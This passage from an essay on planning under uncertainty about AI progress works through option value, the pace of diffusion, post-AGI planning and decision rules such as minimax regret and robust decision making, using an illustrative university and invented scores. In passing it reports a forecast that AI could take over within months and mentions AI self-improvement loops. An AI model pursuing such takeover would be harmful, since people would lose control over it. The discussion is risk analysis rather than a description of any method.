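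The study covered one industry in the early years of the web, so applying it to AI is an inference. Gilbert also studied how organisations responded to a technology that had already arrived, whereas planning for AI progress concerns systems that don't exist yet. Still, the distinction fits the university well, because the university invests readily in AI but plans student numbers, posts and buildings as before.

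### Competition and overinvestment

Competition can push organisations to spend too much on AI as well as too little. In a 2026 BCG survey, most chief executives said their boards were rushing. A company may buy AI systems before it knows how to use them because its rivals have bought them, or sign a long contract for tools that will soon be obsolete. Inertia does not easily explain these failures to plan.

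Herding can explain this failure to plan. In the earlier example, the planning director's peers all planned for slow progress. If they all planned for rapid progress instead, with the same penalties for being wrong, she would plan for slow progress only if she thought rapid progress was less than 17% likely. At any probability between 17% and 83%, she does whatever her peers do. A few well-publicised decisions could therefore turn a sector from neglecting AI to overspending on it, even if nobody's beliefs had changed.

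Short reward periods can also discourage planning. A board that announces an AI purchase this quarter gets attention from investors and newspapers, but it gets much less for shortening a lease or delaying a building in case AI improves. Directors who want credit before their terms end may therefore prefer a large AI contract to a review of the ten-year plan.

Competition might eventually correct the neglect. A law firm with short leases and fewer junior staff could undercut rivals committed to offices they no longer needed. Competition would work best where customers can switch easily and commitments are short. The correction would come too late for a university that discovered in 2036 that students preferred a cheaper rival, because the university would still have more than twenty years of loan repayments left.

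## When is it reasonable to wait, or to leave AGI out of the plan?

An organisation can reasonably wait if it would still have time to prepare after learning that AI was about to affect it. It can leave AGI out of a plan if AGI would not change which plan is best. There are three serious arguments for waiting or leaving AGI out. Waiting lets an organisation learn more before it spends money. New technology may spread slowly enough to give plenty of warning. And AGI might change the world so much that no plan made today would still matter.

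### The value of waiting

Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until better information arrives. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed it in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Suppose a government is considering a dam that would flood a valley. If it waits and learns that the valley is more valuable than it thought, it can still preserve the valley, which it couldn't do after building the dam. Arrow and Fisher showed that the chance of learning something useful counts against an irreversible project, even for a government that doesn't mind taking risks.

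Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the idea to companies in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). In one of their examples, a factory costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year for ever, with no running costs. A widget sells for $200 today, but from next year the price will be either $300 or $100 for good, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10%, the expected gain in today's money is $600 if the company builds now, and $773 if it waits a year and builds only if the price rises. A profitable project can therefore be worth more if the company delays it.

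Some preparations for AI are also hard to undo. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor cite a Harvard Business Review survey of more than 1,000 executives, in which 21% had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, while only 2% had done so because of AI they had already put to work. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that dismissed employees take with them the unwritten knowledge that a company needs to use AI well. A company that cut too early would have to pay to recruit and train people again.

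But option value also counts against long commitments that ignore AI. The university's thirty-year loan for a 600-seat theatre is the kind of irreversible investment that Arrow and Fisher had in mind. If its planners put off thinking about AI because the future is uncertain, but still sign the loan, they will have given up their flexibility on the expensive decision and kept it only on the cheaper one.

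### Preparing now or in a year

The university can compare preparing now with waiting a year, using invented figures. Suppose preparing for good AI tutors would cost £2 million in either case. Let q be the probability that the year's news shows the preparation to be unnecessary. If the university waits, there is a 12% chance that the tutors arrive before it can finish preparing, which would cost it £L million.

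Preparing now costs 2. If the university waits, it spends the 2 only if the news hasn't made preparation unnecessary. Waiting therefore costs 2 × (1 − q) on average, plus an average loss of 0.12 × L. It is cheaper than preparing now when 2q is greater than 0.12L.

| Loss if the tutors arrive too soon (L) | Average loss from waiting | Waiting is cheaper if q is above |
|---|---|---|
| £5 million | £0.6 million | 30% |
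| £10 million | £1.2 million | 60% |
| £14 million | £1.68 million | 84% |
| £20 million | £2.4 million | No possible value |

If the possible loss is £20 million, waiting is never better, because the university can save at most £2 million by waiting and expects to lose £2.4 million. If the news is reliable, it can't show preparation to be unnecessary in the 12% of cases where the tutors arrive too soon, so q is at most 88% and the expected saving is at most £1.76 million. Waiting is therefore never better once the possible loss exceeds about £14.7 million.

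The example also assumes that early preparation works perfectly and that late preparation costs no more, though organisations usually pay extra to prepare in a hurry. If preparing a year later cost £3 million, q would have to exceed 73% instead of 60% when the possible loss is £10 million. The example ignores the interest the university could earn on £2 million while it waited, which would slightly favour waiting. It also covers only one year, whereas a real university could keep delaying each year until it was too late to prepare.

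The university could also do some of the work now and leave the rest until later. Suppose £0.3 million of the £2 million would pay for drawings and negotiations, and that completing these would speed up the remaining work enough to cut the chance of being too late from 12% to 3%. If q is 50% and the possible loss is £20 million, preparing fully now costs £2 million. On average, simply waiting costs £3.4 million, while doing the groundwork and then waiting costs about £1.75 million. Waiting is therefore sometimes reasonable for organisations with a lot to lose, but only after they have done some groundwork.

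### Warning and lead time

Waiting is safe only if an organisation's warning is at least as long as its lead time, the time from deciding to prepare until the preparation works. The 12% in the example is the chance that the university's warning is shorter than its lead time.

Lead times vary greatly within one organisation. The university can change its rules on chatbots in a few weeks. But if it hires its 200 extra lecturers and then finds that it doesn't need them, it may prefer to leave posts empty as people retire or resign. Only 4% of its 1,200 lecturers leave each year, so this would take more than four years, and the university would need that much notice that AI tutors were going to reduce its need for lecturers.

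The notice begins only when the evidence persuades the decision-makers, which may be long after the change begins. The acceleration that METR estimated at Anthropic seems to have started around October 2025, but METR did not publish its report until November 2026. A planner who relied on published evidence would have lost about a year of warning, and a sceptical governing board might have wanted another year of data.

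Lead time is also why Toby Ord, in his Forethought essay, advises against waiting for forecasters to agree. He expects agreement to come too late for careful preparation. The disagreement in November 2026 fits his prediction. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thought AI could take over within six to twelve months, and there were still many sceptics. If Christiano is right, an organisation waiting for experts to agree has almost no time left to prepare.

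Ord may be too pessimistic about smaller questions. The university could wait for trials that compare students taught by AI tutors with students taught by lecturers. It doesn't need to know when AI will transform civilisation, and the trial results could arrive years before forecasters agree about AGI.

Ord also warns that uncertainty doesn't entitle anyone to pick the most convenient date, a mistake he expects many government ministers to make when experts explain how uncertain the timing is. This warning helps separate good reasons for waiting from bad ones. In his volcano example, the mayor could sensibly leave everyone at home if the town could evacuate in a day and its instruments gave a week's notice. The mayor would still need working instruments and an evacuation plan, and could not use the same reasoning to approve a new hospital on the slope.

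### Slow diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor give the best reason to expect a long warning. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they divide technological change into four stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people and firms decide to use them, and society gradually reorganises around them. They call the last stage diffusion. Each stage has its own speed limit, so rapid invention doesn't guarantee rapid effects.

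Their main precedent is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power hardly showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little by installing electric motors in old buildings. They gained much more when they redesigned whole factories around production lines, which also meant changing how they hired, trained and organised workers.

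Safety concerns slow the spread of AI further. Narayanan and Kapoor list about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and most still relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. A more complex tool for predicting sepsis, from the health software company Epic, seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is little help to a doctor who hasn't yet noticed the infection. Hospitals that waited could learn from this failure without experiencing it themselves.

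Figures on how many people have tried AI can exaggerate how far it has spread. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. In a 2025 guide to their argument in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor report that almost a year after ChatGPT's "thinking" models were released, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. These figures are old by AI standards, but they show how large the gap between access and use can be.

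The best recent evidence comes from software engineering, where AI is most capable and companies have adopted it fastest. AI as Normal Technology describes research on 100,000 developers who use GitHub, a website for sharing code. AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more software releases. Narayanan and Kapoor explain the difference by dividing the work into deciding what to build, writing it, and checking and delivering it. AI has greatly sped up the writing, but people still have to make the decisions and take responsibility for the result, so the first and last stages now limit the pace.

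Employment has also changed slowly. Research by Federal Reserve economists found that the number of software engineers in the United States was still growing, though about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. In March 2025, New York State began asking companies that announced mass layoffs whether AI was a reason. By late May 2026 only one had said yes, and it accounted for 46 of about 25,000 workers. But companies may have preferred not to report AI as a reason, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that AI affects jobs mainly through slower hiring. The university should worry about slower hiring because its graduates are looking for their first jobs.

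In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, the historian of technology Lee Vinsel (2026) argued in November that, outside software, people were taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable". For most organisations, the record so far supports waiting on decisions they could carry out within a year or two, but it gives less support for waiting on decisions that would take ten years.

### Agents, rivals and customers

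Slow diffusion in the past doesn't guarantee that AI will spread slowly. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts an early arrival of AGI, goes further in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, predicting that within two to ten years AI will start to improve itself in a loop, producing systems so capable that today's limits on diffusion no longer matter.

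The two groups jointly set out their disagreement in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025). The forecasters expected progress to speed up sharply around the time AI automates AI research, and the world to change radically within a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor expected gradual, year-on-year economic growth.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not rule out an exception. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a machine learning conference that their framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for example through self-improving AI. He still didn't expect any laboratory achievement to put everyone out of work suddenly. In September 2026, he predicted that even if AI did every task that people could specify, humans would still be needed for the hard-to-define work in between. But he thought a fully closed loop of self-improvement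 could upset the balance, and that regulators should focus on it.

The likelihood of such a loop is disputed. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), estimates that AI's contribution to its own improvement would have to be five to ten times stronger for the loop to sustain itself. He warns that he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge in their guide that they could be wrong, and add that they would then more likely be wrong "wholesale" than slightly. A small error might shorten an organisation's warning from fifteen years to twelve, while a wholesale error could shorten it to a few months.

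AI agents might also spread faster than earlier tools, because an agent that can operate existing software may require less reorganisation. *The depressing reality of AI adoption* describes OpenClaw, an agent that Peter Steinberger began as a weekend project in November 2025. By the end of January 2026 it had more than 150,000 stars on GitHub. Giving a star takes one click, so the total is evidence of interest rather than serious use. According to a comment in the forum discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan would have changed his assessment significantly if a fairly general personal assistant had worked straight away in 2025 or 2026. OpenClaw's popularity shows that people want such an assistant, but it doesn't show that OpenClaw works reliably.

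Even if most organisations adopt AI slowly, their rivals may not. Offsetting Behaviour's *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026) discusses a claim by the trading firm Citadel Securities that slow-moving institutions will prevent AI from displacing workers rapidly. An obvious objection is the economist Joseph Schumpeter's idea that new firms push out old ones, which is what "Schumpeterian displacement" refers to. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* (2026), the interviewer, Yascha Mounk, raised the similar possibility that existing companies may struggle to reform, but new ones could organise themselves around AI from the beginning.

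New companies also take time to grow, because they need customers, staff and often licences. Customers can switch to AI faster. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of Chegg, which sold homework help and laid off workers after students began to use AI instead. Chegg's own speed in adopting AI would not have changed how quickly students left. A university has more protection, because employers recognise its degrees and a chatbot cannot award one. But its students can start using a better AI tutor on the day it comes out, and may then question whether lectures are worth paying for.

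Slow diffusion also helps less if the organisation is slow to respond. Narayanan told Persuasion that researchers and policymakers took well over a decade to respond to the effects of social media. A government that needs ten years to recognise a problem and another five to reform its training system has a lead time of fifteen years, so it would have to start almost at once even if AI took two decades to spread. Narayanan wants governments to respond faster, and the argument he makes with Kapoor supports adapting steadily, not leaving AI out of plans.

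### Plans for a world after AGI

The third argument is that planning for AGI is pointless because AGI would upset everything. BCG, the consultancy that advises company heads to prepare for uneven AI, defends this with a version of Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that people who can't know whether God exists should choose the belief with the best possible outcome. BCG reasons that no strategy would help a company if AI matched the best humans at everything, so the company should choose the strategy that works best in the other futures.

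Charities face a similar problem. *The future will be weirder than that*, an essay about animal advocacy, argues that transformative AI and factory farming could not plausibly coexist. A twenty-year campaign for larger cages would therefore be obsolete if transformative AI arrived in year ten. The essay concludes that advocates must account for this, but a campaigner could also decide to plan only for futures in which farms still look much as they do now.

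BCG's reasoning is valid if all choices turn out equally well, or equally badly, after AGI. The university could test this by comparing buying the teaching block with renting rooms. The invented scores below show how well each choice turns out.

| Choice | AI never rivals lecturers | AGI arrives and cancels all debts | AGI arrives and debts remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the block with a thirty-year loan | 10 | 0 | −20 |
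| Rent rooms | 7 | 0 | −2 |

If AGI would cancel all debts, the university should buy the block however likely AGI is, because the choice would make no difference after AGI arrives. If debts would remain, renting is better once the chance of AGI during the loan is above about one in seven, and the main forecasts all put it higher than that. The argument for leaving AGI out of the plan therefore depends on whether today's choices would still have consequences after it arrives.

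Many long-term financial obligations would probably remain after AGI. A bank can demand that a university repay its loan whether students learn from people or machines. Pension promises last even longer. A 30-year-old who joins a scheme in 2027, retires at 67 and lives to 90 will draw a pension until 2087. If AGI arrived in 2040 and put her out of work, she would need that pension even more. Governments might cancel debts or replace pensions with something else, but a pension fund can't assume that they will.

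The world would also go through years of change before settling into whatever followed AGI. In his Forethought essay, Ord imagines transformative AI arriving in 2035 and suggests that increasingly powerful systems might already have pushed unemployment above 10%. By then, other companies might also have replaced today's leaders after a collapse in AI investment. A charity for unemployed people would be busiest in those years, so it would need staff and money beforehand.

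AGI might also exist without being widely available. BCG gives an example that weakens its own argument. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals using its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, though it later reversed the order. If a government restricted AGI in the same way, most companies would keep using weaker systems, perhaps for years, and would still have to cover their costs and compete.

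AI could be very disruptive without meeting a strict definition of AGI. In his preface to Naam's article, the economics blogger Noah Smith says he doesn't know how much the debate over self-improving AI matters in practice, because he expects AI to be superhuman in most or all respects before long. He may be wrong, but an organisation that dismisses AGI as impossible to plan for still has to consider AI that does half of the organisation's work.

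Some futures make an organisation's plans irrelevant. If AI killed everyone, or made everyone so rich that nobody cared about debts, it would not matter whether the university had bought or rented, so its estates committee can leave those futures out when choosing a building. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about the distant future. They compare predicting it to predicting computers at the start of the Industrial Revolution, though people at that time could still have prepared for factories.

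### Organisations that can wait

An organisation can safely wait if it could adapt within a year or so, has few long commitments and would survive adapting late. Good examples are a village café that rents its premises by the year and a small accountancy firm with a short lease, no debt and a few partners who could change how they work within months, provided they notice when clients begin to leave. A food charity that spends its donations within a year can also plan without a view on AGI, although a sharp rise in unemployment would increase demand for its help.

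Pension funds, universities, and governments responsible for schools, training and benefits can't safely leave AI progress out of their long-range plans, because they make promises that last for decades and need years to change their plans. The same is true of companies that build power stations or sign twenty-year leases, even if they rarely use AI themselves. Any of these organisations can reasonably decide to change nothing if it has checked how its commitments would turn out if AI became much better.

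Hospitals are a mixed case. Regulators and doctors are cautious about new diagnostic tools, so a hospital should get plenty of warning before it has to replace its equipment. But training a radiologist takes years, so it would be risky either to stop training them because of a forecast or to assume that the hospital will need as many in 2045.

Most large organisations can delay some decisions but not others. The university can put off choosing an AI tutor until it sees how well the available ones work. It doesn't have to sign the loan until shortly before building starts, and meanwhile it can ask what lenders would charge for fifteen years instead of thirty. It has to think about permanent posts sooner, because it intends to start hiring this year.

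## How can an organisation choose a strategy when the probabilities are disputed?

An organisation can choose a strategy without agreeing on probabilities. It can compare how each option performs in several futures, then work out how likely a future must be before a different option becomes the better choice. Often one option is best across a wide range of probabilities, so people who disagree about AI can still agree on a plan. Economists and statisticians have proposed several rules for making the comparison, and each has a known weakness.

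### Four decision rules

The university intends to start hiring this year, so it has to choose a plan while forecasters still disagree. Suppose it has three options. The fixed plan, which it has already adopted, includes permanent posts and a thirty-year loan. The staged plan is to hire lecturers in small groups, rent rooms at first and build only if student numbers hold up. The full rebuild is to redesign every course around AI tutors now and hire few lecturers.

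The planning office scores each plan in three futures. If progress is slow, AI tutors never rival lecturers within the plan's ten years. If it is steady, they can teach some first-year courses unaided by the end of that period. If it is rapid, they can teach most of a degree within four years. The scores are illustrative and combine money with the quality of teaching. A score of 0 means the university has just enough money to pay its staff and lenders without closing courses.

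| Plan | Slow | Steady | Rapid | Expected value | Worst score | Largest regret | Futures with 0 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan | 10 | 4 | −8 | 2.8 | −8 | 17 | 2 of 3 |
| Staged plan | 7 | 6 | 2 | 5.2 | 2 | 7 | 3 of 3 |
| Full rebuild | −4 | 5 | 9 | 2.6 | −4 | 14 | 2 of 3 |

Expected value is the average score, weighted by probability. The assumed probabilities in the table are 40% for slow progress and 30% each for steady and rapid progress. The staged plan's expected value is 0.4 × 7 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.3 × 2, or 5.2, the highest of the three plans.

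Maximin means choosing the plan whose worst possible score is highest, and it needs no probabilities. The fixed plan could score as low as −8 and the full rebuild as low as −4, while the staged plan never scores below 2.

In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage proposed minimax regret, a rule for choosing the plan whose largest regret is smallest. Regret is the difference between a plan's score in a given future and the best score available in that future. If progress is rapid, the full rebuild scores highest, at 9, and the fixed plan scores −8, so the fixed plan's regret is 17. The staged plan's largest regret is 7, when progress is rapid, and the full rebuild's is 14, when progress is slow, so the university would choose the staged plan over the other two.

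Robust satisficing means setting an acceptable score and choosing the plan that reaches it in the most futures. The economist Herbert Simon used "satisficing" to mean accepting an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. If the university needs a score of at least 0, only the staged plan reaches that in all three futures.

The staged plan ranks first under all four rules. It scores well partly because delaying the building has value. With different scores, the rules could rank different plans first.

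### The probabilities that would change the choice

Only expected value requires probabilities, but the university can use it without settling on a single figure. Suppose everyone accepts a 30% chance of steady progress but disagrees about p, the chance of rapid progress. The chance of slow progress is then 0.7 − p, and the expected values are:

- fixed plan: 8.2 − 18p
- staged plan: 6.7 − 5p
- full rebuild: −1.3 + 13p

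The staged plan beats the fixed plan when 13p is more than 1.5, which means p is above about 12%. It beats the full rebuild when 18p is less than 8, which means p is below about 44%. A board member who puts the chance of rapid progress at 15% and another who puts it at 40% disagree sharply about AI, but both should vote for the staged plan. They only need to agree that the chance is between about 12% and 44%, and they don't need a date for AGI.

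The range also depends on the probability of steady progress, which they may dispute too. If that probability is 10%, the staged plan is best when p is between 19% and 56%. If it is 50%, the range is 4% to 33%. The board should therefore check a few combinations before concluding that its disagreement doesn't matter.

The organisation should also check how much it would lose by choosing the staged plan if p is outside the range. With the probability of steady progress held at 30%, p can be anything from 0% to 70%. Across those values, the staged plan's expected value is never more than 4.6 points below that of the best plan. The gap can reach 9.5 points for the full rebuild and 12.2 for the fixed plan.

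The university can't simply take p from published forecasts of AGI. AI might be able to teach a degree long before it meets a strict definition of AGI, so the board has to estimate the probability of the change that would affect its own lecturers and students.

### Objections to the rules

Maximin compares plans only by their worst cases. Suppose the staged plan scored 2 in every future, and slow progress, in which the fixed plan scores 10, was almost certain. Maximin would still favour the staged plan. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of models that combine the climate and the economy, describes decisions based on maximin as often too conservative.

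The economist Daniel Ellsberg objected on similar grounds in 1956 to such caution in two-player games. He thought it suited only a "reluctant duelist", someone who is forced to decide and wants only to lose as little as possible. Some organisations are in roughly that position. If a score of −8 would bankrupt the university, its board could sensibly give the worst case far more weight than a richer university's board would.

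Another problem with minimax regret is that adding an option nobody wants can change the choice. Suppose someone proposes mortgaging the whole campus to buy shares in AI companies. The plan scores −30 if progress is slow or steady and 30 if it is rapid. The best score under rapid progress rises from 9 to 30, so the other plans' regrets in that case rise.

| Plan | Largest regret without the gamble | Largest regret with the gamble |
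|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan | 17 | 38 |
| Staged plan | 7 | 28 |
| Full rebuild | 14 | 21 |
| Gamble | – | 40 |

The rule now selects the full rebuild, although the gamble has the largest regret and the other plans' scores are the same as before. With steady progress at 30%, the gamble would have the highest expected value only if the chance of rapid progress were above about 61%. The university could list only the plans it would seriously consider, but it would have to decide which plans those are before applying the rule. A manager who wanted the full rebuild could also propose the gamble just to change the result.

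*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a study for the research institute RAND, summarises several faults that Savage described in the rule. It can be too sensitive to unlikely disasters. When a group uses it, an opinion counts equally whether one member or nineteen hold it, and members can manipulate the result by misstating their views. The study still uses regret because it reflects how people may later judge a decision, once they know what the best choice would have been.

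The result of robust satisficing depends on which score counts as acceptable. If the university needed 3 instead of 0, each plan would pass in two of the three futures, so the plans would tie. If it needed 8, the staged plan would fail in all three. The board should base the acceptable score on a real requirement, such as meeting its loan payments, and set it before seeing the plans' scores.

When people have no idea what the probabilities are, they may treat every future as equally likely. The staged plan then has an expected value of 5 and the full rebuild 3.3. But suppose the planners split rapid progress into two futures, one with cheap AI tutors and one with expensive tutors, and each plan scores the same in both. Although nobody has learned anything new about AI, equal weights now give rapid progress a probability of one half, which lowers the staged plan's expected value to 4.25 and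 raises the full rebuild's to 4.75.

Every rule also depends on the scores. If the university kept enough lecturers during the full rebuild to score 3 under slow progress instead of −4, maximin would choose the rebuild, and minimax regret would rate it equal to the staged plan. No rule accounts for a future that the planners left out, such as one in which a government suddenly restricts access to the best AI systems, which would hurt the full rebuild most. Planners' time is usually better spent improving the scores and the list of futures than debating which rule to use.

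### Ambiguity aversion

Many people dislike not knowing the odds, even when they have no reason to think the odds are bad. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, demonstrated this with two imaginary urns, each holding 100 balls that are either red or black. The first urn has 50 of each colour, but the player doesn't know how many of each are in the second.

The player wins $100 for drawing a red ball and may choose either urn. Most of the people Ellsberg asked preferred the urn with the known mixture. They preferred the same urn when the prize was for drawing a black ball instead. No set of probabilities fits both choices, because the first implies that less than half of the urn with the unknown mixture is red, and the second that less than half of it is black.

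This preference for known odds is called ambiguity aversion. Ellsberg asked leading economists and statisticians his questions and gave them time to reconsider. Several kept to their answers, including Savage, even though those answers contradicted his own theory of rational choice. A minority preferred the unknown urn, a choice Ellsberg thought equally reasonable. Later experiments often found the same patterns, but the strength of the aversion is uncertain. *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, by Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve, found only a secondary effect.

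Ellsberg concluded that many people act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than they believe. He proposed a rule to describe this behaviour. For each option, a person calculates the expected value using their best estimate of the probabilities, and then the lowest expected value under any probabilities they consider reasonable. They take a weighted average of the two, giving the first more weight the more confident they are in their best estimate.

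Suppose the university's best estimate of the chance of rapid progress is 10%, but it considers anything from 5% to 50% reasonable. The chance of steady progress is still 30%. On the best estimate, the fixed plan has an expected value of 6.4 and the staged plan 6.2. At 50%, the worst case for both, the fixed plan's expected value falls to −0.8 and the staged plan's to 4.2. If the university has 75% confidence in its estimate, Ellsberg's rule gives the fixed plan 4.6 and the staged plan 5.7. The university then acts as if the chance of rapid progress were 20%. It would choose the fixed plan only if its confidence were above about 96%.

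### Averaging the disputed probabilities

Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, would advise the university to average the disputed probabilities and choose the plan with the highest expected value. Someone with no reason to expect more red balls than black in Ellsberg's second urn should put the chance of red at 50%, and so should be indifferent between the urns.

The statistician Howard Raiffa defended this view with an argument about another of Ellsberg's urns. The urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow".

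Raiffa imagined a coin toss that decides which bet a person makes. In the first arrangement, the person bets on red after heads and on "black or yellow" after tails. In the second, the person bets on black after heads and on "red or yellow" after tails. People with the usual preferences should choose the first arrangement, because they prefer its bet whichever way the coin lands. Yet whatever colour is drawn from the urn, each arrangement wins on exactly one side of the coin. Both therefore offer a 50% chance of winning, and there is no reason to prefer one to the other.

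Ellsberg replied that Raiffa had changed the problem by adding the coin. The objection is fair, because someone who faces only one of the bets has no coin toss to even out the odds. But Raiffa's argument still shows that someone who dislikes unknown odds can prefer one of two equally good gambles to the other.

Averaging its members' estimates would help the university's board choose a plan. Suppose three members put the chance of rapid progress at 5%, 25% and 60%. Alone, the first would choose the fixed plan, the second the staged plan and the third the full rebuild. Their average is 30%, which makes the staged plan clearly best. It would still be best if the board gave double weight to the lowest estimate, for an average of about 24%, or to the highest, for about 38%.

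This works less well when the average falls close to 12% or 44%, because a small change in the weights could reverse the decision. It also fails when the members disagree about what counts as success, because an average of their scores would hide the disagreement. They would do better to score the plans separately under each view and look for one both groups could accept.

### Robust decision making

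Robust decision making (RDM) is a method for testing strategies in many more futures than a committee could discuss, often with several ideas of success. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, describes it as using computers to make better decisions, not better predictions. Its users follow a cycle:

1. They propose a strategy.
2. They use a computer model to calculate how it would perform in hundreds or even millions of plausible futures.
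3. They search for futures in which it performs badly and work out what those futures have in common.
4. They revise the strategy to deal with the problem, then test it again.
5. When they can't improve it any further, they consider how likely the remaining bad futures would have to be before another strategy became the better choice.

In their 2003 study, Lempert and colleagues applied the method to economic growth and the environment over the twenty-first century. They adapted a simple model called Wonderland, which tracks the economy, population and environment of the richer "North" and the developing "South". Their version had 43 uncertain inputs, which they limited to values consistent with past trends and a range of published forecasts.

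Because people disagree about what matters, they judged each strategy by four measures. Two covered only the North and two covered the whole world, and one of each pair also counted damage to the environment. They expressed failure as regret, in percentage points of annual improvement. A regret of one point is roughly the difference between the progress of the twentieth century and that of a full century like the 1930s and 1940s.

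The team began with strategies that would speed up the reduction in pollution per unit of output by a fixed amount. A slight speed-up looked promising if the aim was higher incomes and longer lives in the North. But it failed in many futures for people who cared about the environment or the South. No other fixed amount worked well across all the futures and values.

The team then tried a strategy that set environmental milestones and changed policy to meet them. It did better than any fixed strategy, but the team used the computer to find futures in which it also failed. The final version, called Safety Valve, set milestones for ten years ahead and adjusted policy every year to reach them, provided the cost stayed within a limit. It performed well compared with the alternatives on all four measures in nearly all the futures.

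Safety Valve still failed in a few futures. The team brought in probabilities only at this stage, to find out how likely those futures would have to be before another strategy became the better choice. They also asked a group of RAND colleagues to invent surprises that broke with current trends, and tested Safety Valve against those.

Lempert and colleagues presented the study as a demonstration and made no policy recommendations. The RAND colleagues stood in for the governments and people the policies would affect, and Wonderland left out education and scientific research. But the study does show how the method can improve a plan, since Safety Valve came from examining how earlier strategies failed.

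The university could run a small version in a spreadsheet. Ten possible arrival years for good AI tutors, five levels of demand for degrees and four interest rates make 200 futures. Suppose the staged plan falls below 0 in 30 of them, 24 of those because demand collapses soon after the university borrows to build. The planners could switch to a building that would be easy to let to other tenants, then run the plan again.

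If the revised plan still fails in eight futures, the board can compare it with the full rebuild. Suppose that, on average, the revised plan scores 12 points less than the rebuild in those eight futures and 4 points more in the other 192. If q is the combined probability of the eight futures, the rebuild is better only when 12q > 4(1 − q), or when q is above 25%. The board can then discuss whether q is above 25% instead of trying to agree on probabilities for all 200 futures.

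Failing in eight of 200 futures does not mean that a plan has a 4% chance of failure, because the planners decided how many arrival years and interest rates to include. If they added more late arrival years, the percentage would change. Treating it as a probability would bring back the problem with equal weights.

The method also has some of the weaknesses of the rules it uses. If planners measure failure by regret, including a very risky plan can still distort the comparison, so they should also check whether each plan achieves an acceptable score. Lempert and colleagues warn that the greatest danger is leaving out important futures. They advise including doubtful ones and removing them later if they prove implausible.

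They also accept that a robust strategy doesn't suit everyone. An entrepreneur willing to risk a great deal for a fortune may prefer a strategy that succeeds spectacularly in a few futures and fails in the rest. Most universities, pension funds and governments have more reason to avoid large losses.

### Applications to AI

In *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty*, Lempert, Warren and colleagues (2016) used RDM to plan a mix of munitions and found one strategy that was robust over a wide range of futures. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) compares several models of the climate and economy without assigning probabilities to them. As its title indicates, seeking a policy that works across the models favours faster cuts in emissions.

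If anyone has applied the full method to AI progress, the results are not well known. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, recommends the method for AI governance but does not apply it. Mengesha argues that plans based on a forecast tend to fail either because people cannot agree on the forecast and so do nothing, or because they trust it and are unprepared when it proves wrong. Mengesha also argues that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing harm and assume that prevention will work. The paper proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers and governments would record in advance how they would respond to particular scenarios, so that others could test those responses.

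*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, RAND's review of AGI forecasting, applies robustness without modelling it. It recommends that governments employ technical experts and get better at evaluating AI systems, because both would be useful whether transformative AI arrived in 2030 or 2050. By contrast, strict near-term safety rules make sense mainly if transformative AI arrives early, and a wait-and-see approach to retraining workers relies on it arriving late. These judgements are plausible, but they rest on argument and could change if someone calculated the costs.

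The review also considers a common claim that governments should plan for early AGI because preparing too little would do more harm than preparing too much. Failing to prepare could leave dangerous systems without safeguards, while evaluation teams set up too soon would still be useful later. But the review also gives the opposing case. Money spent on speculative dangers is not available for present problems, and badly designed rules can protect large companies from smaller rivals or prevent research whose lost benefits nobody can measure. Taken to an extreme, the claim could justify almost any amount of spending on precautions.

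The university's scores show why an organisation should check this claim against its own options. Keeping the fixed plan when progress is rapid produces a regret of 17, and a full rebuild when progress is slow produces a regret of 14, so preparing too much would be almost as bad for the university as preparing too little. The difference might be much larger for a government that only had to choose whether to hire a few dozen AI specialists, because it could easily move them to other work if progress turned out to be slow.

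## How are scenarios of AI progress built, and do they improve decisions?

Planners build scenarios of AI progress by choosing a few important uncertainties, combining their possible outcomes and describing the futures that result. Robust decision making can test a plan in thousands of futures but needs a computer model, whereas a committee can read and discuss five written scenarios in an afternoon. Experiments suggest that scenarios can widen people's view of what might happen and make them favour flexible plans. There is much less evidence that using them improves organisations' results.

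### From 32 combinations to five scenarios

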